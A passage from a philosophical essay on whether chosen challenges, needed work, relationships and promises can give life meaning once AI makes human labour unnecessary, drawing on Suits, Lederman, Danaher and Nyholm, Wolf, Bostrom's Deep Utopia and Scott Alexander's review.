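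Some games are hard to explain in this way. Nobody needed to solve a Rubik's Cube, but people have spent decades learning to do it faster. People also still fence, several generations after they stopped fighting with swords. These examples suggest that people can come to value a skill for itself, though solving a cube may still exercise a more general cleverness that is useful elsewhere.

Games don't have to be competitive, so some people's dislike of competition is less of a difficulty than it seems. Striver and Seeker have no opponents, nor does a climber on an empty mountain, and the table-tennis players who keep a rally going are working together. A life of games in Suits's sense could include a lot of gardening, knitting and cooking, provided that people did these things the hard way because they wanted to.

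A bigger problem for Suits is that many people, like the students who named watching videos as a favourite activity, don't seem to want a challenge in their free time. They may be tired from work or study, and might look for something harder after a year of rest. But some might remain content without a challenge, while Suits assumes that people with nothing to strive for would be miserable. He could still say that these people were missing the best kind of life, but he couldn't use boredom as his evidence.

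Unlike Suits's citizens, people who love games have never had to forget that they were playing. Chess players know that nothing depends on the outcome of a game, and they care about it anyway. But they can also go home to people who need them, so their contentment is weak evidence about a world where people would have only games.

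## Is a chosen challenge as good as one that has to be met?

Suppose the retired engineer climbs a mountain on foot because she likes climbing, although a free, safe lift runs to the top. On another mountain, equally steep but with no lift, a walker has broken his leg near the summit, and she climbs up to him because nobody else is close enough to help. She could be just as absorbed in either climb, and just as tired and proud afterwards, but most people would think the second one mattered more.

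Unlike the climber's first climb, her rescue of the walker leaves someone better off. He needs help whether or not she cares about him, while nobody has a reason to reach the first summit on foot until they decide they want to. She can give up the first climb when it stops being fun, but the walker may die if she gives up the rescue.

The rescue mainly adds objective meaning, if there is such a thing. Suppose the walker was an actor in a training exercise and nobody ever told the rescuer. She would feel just as she would after a real rescue, but she would have saved no one. If she found out, she would probably lose much of the felt meaning too. People in a post-instrumental world would know from the start that nobody's life depended on them, so they could lose both kinds of meaning.

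Suppose someone builds a lift on the second mountain. The engineer should take it, because it would be terrible to climb for six hours to enjoy the challenge while a man lay in pain. A real need gives her a reason to climb only while climbing is the best way to help, so she can't keep that reason by ignoring the lift, as she can keep the challenge when she climbs for pleasure.

### The value of being needed

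In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks whether losing this would make life worse overall. He grew up thinking that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do, but he now thinks that being first has no value in itself. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, since he still saved all those patients.

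But the aliens in this example never sent anyone their penicillin, so Fleming's patients still needed him. An AI would be more like aliens who were going to hand it out the next morning. Fleming's work would then have made almost no difference, and it is much less clear that his life would have gone just as well.

Lederman accepts that this kind of loss is real. He thinks meeting other people's significant needs is good in itself, whether as a nurse or as a banker, and that a world without such work would lack something valuable. But he denies that the loss would outweigh the gains. He argues that most work is worse than professors imagine, and cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan whose 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" delighted overworked young people in China. He also thinks it is a kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it takes away the chance to be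 a hero.

Lederman thinks people could reasonably grieve for needed work, even in a much better world. He compares this to the grief of people in Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The local dialects have words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation and a name for each short stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up too fast to use the names. Older people mourn this, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

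Lederman expects the next generation to feel no such grief. If he is right, the grief would end with people like him, while the loss of value he describes would continue unnoticed. A reader objected that most people, unlike academics, can't find real meaning in hobbies. Lederman replied that academics may be worse at it, because they love their jobs so much. Another reader, four years into retirement, said he spent his time on films, books and video games, didn't look for meaning, and was happy.

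### When the machine does the important part

The rescue is admirable only partly because it was needed. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, assess achievements by four factors: how valuable the result is, how far it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort, time or stress it took, and how voluntary it was. No single factor decides whether something is an achievement. Someone who ran a marathon at gunpoint, for example, would still have achieved something even though they were forced to run.

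The engineer's two climbs differ on these measures. Both also differ from a third case, in which a drone rescues the walker and the engineer keeps its batteries charged.

| | Climbing beside the lift | Rescuing the walker | Looking after the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | Slight | A life | A life, but her own task is minor |
| Her part in it | All of it | All of it | Indirect |
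| Cost to her | High | High | Low |
| Voluntary? | Completely | She could hardly refuse | Yes |

The drone saves the walker as surely as the rescuer would have, but leaves the rescuer with little to be proud of. Danaher and Nyholm call this kind of loss an *achievement gap*. They think it is especially likely when people only maintain machines or follow their instructions, like a warehouse worker who walks a route an algorithm planned. People who design a product and let machines build it keep more of the achievement, though even they lose some if the machines find solutions they don't understand.

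The climb beside the lift does better than the drone on every measure except the value of the result. Danaher and Nyholm regard the results of Lee Sedol's Go victories as neither good nor bad, but they still count the victories as achievements because winning took abilities that deserve praise. They also say that people can't earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. The engineer's refusal to take the lift is arbitrary if she only wants to see the view, but not if she wants to climb the mountain, because the effort is then part of what she wants.

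Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that an achievement gap in one area doesn't show that people will achieve less overall, because AI may also give them new and more valuable things to do. He thinks the trouble with taking orders from an algorithm is a loss of autonomy more than a loss of achievement. His first point is a good reply about work today, but in a post-instrumental world AI would do those new things too. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people could seek achievement in sport, art and family life, but warn that machines might open gaps there as well.

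Markets might not protect meaningful work even while people still have jobs. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) uses an economic model to show that inventing a machine can be profitable even when the machine takes so much meaning out of work that people are worse off overall.

### Something of worth beyond oneself

Danaher and Nyholm take their idea of meaning from the philosopher Susan Wolf. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and a person can act on it. So people must love something, it must be worth loving, and they must be actively engaged with it. A nurse who dreads her shifts fails the first condition, and a man who loves counting blades of grass fails the second. Someone who cared deeply about curing malaria but could only watch while an AI cured it would fail the third.

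Wolf's conditions are easier to meet in a post-instrumental world than they first seem. A cellist who spends years on Bach's suites is actively engaged with something of worth, even though better recordings already exist. Mathematics would be just as worthwhile for the engineer to study. On this view, a chosen challenge is harder to defend when the activity has little worth beyond being challenging. Wolf's own doubtful cases include a person who happily spends all day on Sudoku.

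People may also need to understand what they are engaged with. Lederman describes his own work as a backwater, but he feels part of the human effort to advance knowledge because he can roughly follow what the leading thinkers are doing. He fears that a superintelligence's projects would be too alien to follow even roughly. If the AI explained them well, people might still be able to follow them, up to the limits of what a human mind can grasp.

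### Bostrom's five answers

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom answers the problem of purpose with "five rings of defence", a phrase The Independent quotes him using. He explains most of them to Clearer Thinking, adding one at a time.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he admits is an intellectually uninteresting answer but thinks may be the most important one. He thinks people who sneer at it might change their minds if they tried the pleasures that advanced technology could offer. He then turns to rich experience, such as delight in beauty, in understanding a truth or in admiring goodness. Some traditional ideas of heaven consist almost entirely of such experience. Pleasure and rich experience would both make life better without giving anyone a purpose. The engineer could enjoy the view from the summit just as much if she took the lift instead of climbing.

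The third answer is activity that people do for its own sake, such as dancing or wandering along a ridge with a friend. The fourth is artificial purpose, which adds a goal and limits how people may reach it. The engineer's goal could be to get to the top on foot, which rules out taking the lift, just as the rules of golf forbid carrying the ball to the hole.

Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, doubts that sport would remain exciting enough to provide such goals. A computer that fully understood genes and training could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years. If everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor would have the best one, and the contest would mostly be an argument over which advantages were unfair. These problems are serious for the Olympics, but they matter less to someone who wants to climb a mountain and doesn't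 mind if others could do it faster.

Bostrom's last answer is ties to other people and to traditions. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for someone, and a family tradition doesn't continue if machines perform it while the family does something else. Alexander thinks this is the best the book can offer people who want a purpose that nobody invented for their benefit. He also wonders how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, though they could still give thanks.

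Bostrom suspects that many such reasons for acting already exist, but that urgent needs keep people from noticing them. Once nobody was hungry or ill, people might care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. The economist Robin Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that people in such a future would be unlikely to share Bostrom's values at all. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which earlier cultures valued highly.

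Hammerton points out a larger gap. Bostrom argues that beauty and pleasure could make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning. So Bostrom and a pessimist could agree on everything a utopian life would contain and still disagree about whether it would be better than a life today.

### A purpose that comes from someone else

Ties to other people are the most important of Bostrom's answers for the two climbs, because they can give the engineer a goal that she didn't make up. In his example, person A wants person B to have what B wants, and B wants A to do a certain thing herself. A then has to do it, because nobody else can give B what he wants.

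Suppose the engineer's grandson asks her to make him a wooden boat, and she promises to finish it by his birthday. An AI could produce a better boat in minutes, or an exact copy of the one she would have made. If she gave him the copy and lied about it, he might be just as pleased, but he still wouldn't have a boat that his grandmother had made. Premise 2 of the redundancy argument is false in this case, because the result he asked for includes her making the boat, and AI can't bring that about without her effort.

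Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a friend's wedding speech. Even if the speech was excellent, the couple may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote every word, because they wanted their friend to think about them.

The same reasoning can also produce purposes that seem fake. Bostrom suggests that people could deliberately come to want things from their friends, which Arena Magazine describes as a "gift of purpose". In Alexander's version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and has a machine make her sad if she can't do it herself. The climber can then save her from sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky. It resembles the rescue of an actor, except that the actor has arranged to suffer real pain.

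The boat is different because the boy would want it even if his grandmother had plenty to do. This is a useful test of whether such a purpose is more than a favour to the person who receives it. It also shows why people couldn't get all their purposes from one another's generosity. If everyone wanted things only to give others something to do, they would be like two guests who each insist on eating whatever the other prefers and can't choose a meal because neither has a preference of their own.

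A purpose of this kind usually has lower stakes than a rescue. The boy will be disappointed if he doesn't get his boat, but he won't die. But plenty of what people do for each other today has stakes this low, and few of them think it pointless.

### The lift is always there

People who take on a chosen challenge have to keep refusing the easy way, but they don't have to deceive themselves to do it. As Alexander notes, climbers know they can already fly towards the top of Everest by helicopter, and they climb anyway.

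But making the restriction part of her goal doesn't guarantee that the engineer will still want to climb after five hours in the rain. She might not, judging by the experiments in which people gave up sooner after AI had helped them and the finding that people are less keen on a charity run when they can see an easier way to raise the money.

Resisting the easy option takes more willpower in some activities than in others. Someone who takes the lift up a mountain today can still climb it next week, but if she looks up a proof even once, she can never discover it for herself. She is also tempted more often in mathematics, because the lift has only a few stations, while an AI is available at every line of the proof. The challenge is therefore harder to protect in mathematics than in mountaineering, even for someone who loves both equally.

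In a series of essays on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, argued that a good future would clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than simply make everything easier. He also argued that offering people an extra option can harm them even if they never take it, because they have to keep resisting it. On this view, a kind AI would not constantly offer people every shortcut. But someone would have to decide which shortcuts to hide, and adults may reasonably object to an AI that hides things for their own good.

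They could avoid that objection by making the decision themselves in advance. Economists call this a *commitment device*. Such devices can work, but most people who might benefit from one don't want it. In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a test for nicotine six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up. Even so, being offered the account made smokers about 3 percentage points more likely to pass, and the difference was similar in a surprise test after a year.

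An AI could make such rules much easier to arrange. The engineer might tell it on Monday not to show her the proof before Friday, even if she begged. If she begged on Wednesday, the AI would have to choose between what she wanted that day and what she had wanted on Monday. Waiting a day before showing her the proof might be a good compromise, because it would keep her from giving in to a moment of frustration but still let her change her mind.

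The choice is much harder when the challenge is dangerous. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without any of utopia's protections, where a climber who falls really dies. Alexander asks what should happen if she lies in a crevasse shouting that she regrets her decision. She could agree on a safe word beforehand, but some people might feel that knowing help was available spoiled the climb. He leaves open whether the law should allow zones without a safe word. Most climbers today seem content with less danger, since they carry phones and know mountain rescue will try to reach them.

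Another solution is to involve someone else. If the engineer and a friend agree to work out a proof together without AI, she would let her friend down by looking up the answer. That would give her a reason not to look, whatever her mood, and would make a challenge she chose freely partly an obligation.

### Could technology just supply the feeling?

All this trouble might seem unnecessary if technology could make people feel their lives had meaning. Alexander points out that people already describe drug trips and mystical visions as the most meaningful experiences of their lives, and that an advanced civilisation could produce such feelings at will. A commenter on *Book review*, another review of Bostrom's book, finds it implausible that people would stay sad about having no philosophy left to discover when they could remove the sadness.

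Alexander thinks many people would regard a chosen challenge as cheating. He reads *Deep Utopia* as a series of answers for people with increasingly strict standards for cheating. Some would be satisfied with real art to appreciate. Others would want the possibility of failure, and still others would want to make a difference to somebody.

The best-known argument on their side is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an *experience machine*, which could make people believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

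That refusal may partly reflect a preference for the life people already have. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them only that their real lives were quite different, about half chose to stay. This suggests that many people don't value contact with reality above everything else. But leaving would also have meant losing everyone they knew, so the result doesn't show that they thought reality unimportant.

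Changing a feeling is not always cheating. Suppose the engineer has a grandson who loves her and work she finds beautiful, but low mood makes both seem empty. A drug that lifted her mood would help her see her life as it was. If the same drug convinced the grass counter that his totals were saving lives, he would be mistaken. Technology could therefore help people feel the objective meaning their lives already had, but it couldn't supply that meaning where it was missing. Someone who doesn't believe in objective meaning has less reason to object to engineered feelings, though they might still dislike being deceived.

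Alexander also imagines a more elaborate version, in which a bored citizen of utopia forgets who he is and lives as Napoleon for a century. He would face real decisions and feel that everything depended on them. But if the simulated soldiers under his command have feelings, he is causing terrible suffering to give himself something to do. If they don't, nobody in his empire needs him, and he is in the same position as the engineer rescuing an actor.

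### What a machine can't do in someone's place

Some challenges remain for people only because AI hasn't mastered them yet. Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably one. Others remain because people want a human to do them. The wooden boat is one of these, and it is less secure than it looks because its purpose depends on what the boy wants. Bostrom wonders whether a generation that grew up with AI companions would think their grandparents' preference for human ones was just a hang-up. A few challenges seem to belong to people by their nature, because having a machine do them in someone's place would make them a different activity.

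*Keeping one's word* is the clearest case, though only for some promises. If the engineer promises her neighbour that his fence will be mended by Friday, she can send a robot, but if she promises to visit him in hospital, she has to go herself. An AI can still remind her, drive her there and suggest what to say, so the visit may take very little effort even though only she can make it. Keeping a promise to learn his favourite piece on the piano would take more effort.

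*Raising one's own child* is a mixture. Lederman describes Bostrom's argument that a parent who would sometimes snap at a child would be selfish to insist on doing the job if a robot would never snap. The argument is convincing when a lot depends on the result. A mother whose son has a dangerous fever should let the better doctor treat him, just as the rescuer should take the lift. The argument is much less convincing for a bedtime story. Lederman suggests that with small needs like this one, the value people get from helping each other may outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

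If the robot does everything for the boy, his mother can't be much of a mother to him, even though the robot can't take her place. A relationship consists largely of what people do together over the years, including the times they lose patience and apologise. So parents could still have a long and demanding task, though mainly where a mistake would do little harm.

Lederman gives making oneself into a certain kind of person as an example of a job that no machine can take away, but it may be less safe than he thinks. If the engineer could become patient by asking for a small change to her brain, years of practice would be optional. She would still have to choose what sort of person to be, but she would no longer have to work to become that person.

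*Deciding together how to live* would probably leave people more to argue about. Alexander suggests politics, which Bostrom barely considers, as a source of meaning because even a society with no material problems would have to settle questions such as whether to allow deadly climbing zones. An AI could predict how everyone would vote and propose a compromise that most of them would accept. But predicting that people will agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed to it, just as predicting that the engineer will make a promise doesn't commit her to keeping it.

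Such decisions would also have real consequences, since some climbers would die if people voted for zones without rescue. Politics would therefore be more like the rescue than the climb beside the lift, because the result would matter to people who never chose to take part. Citizens could still give up the challenge by approving whatever the AI recommended, much as correspondence chess players came to follow their engines. They would have more excuse than the players, since a bad decision could hurt someone.
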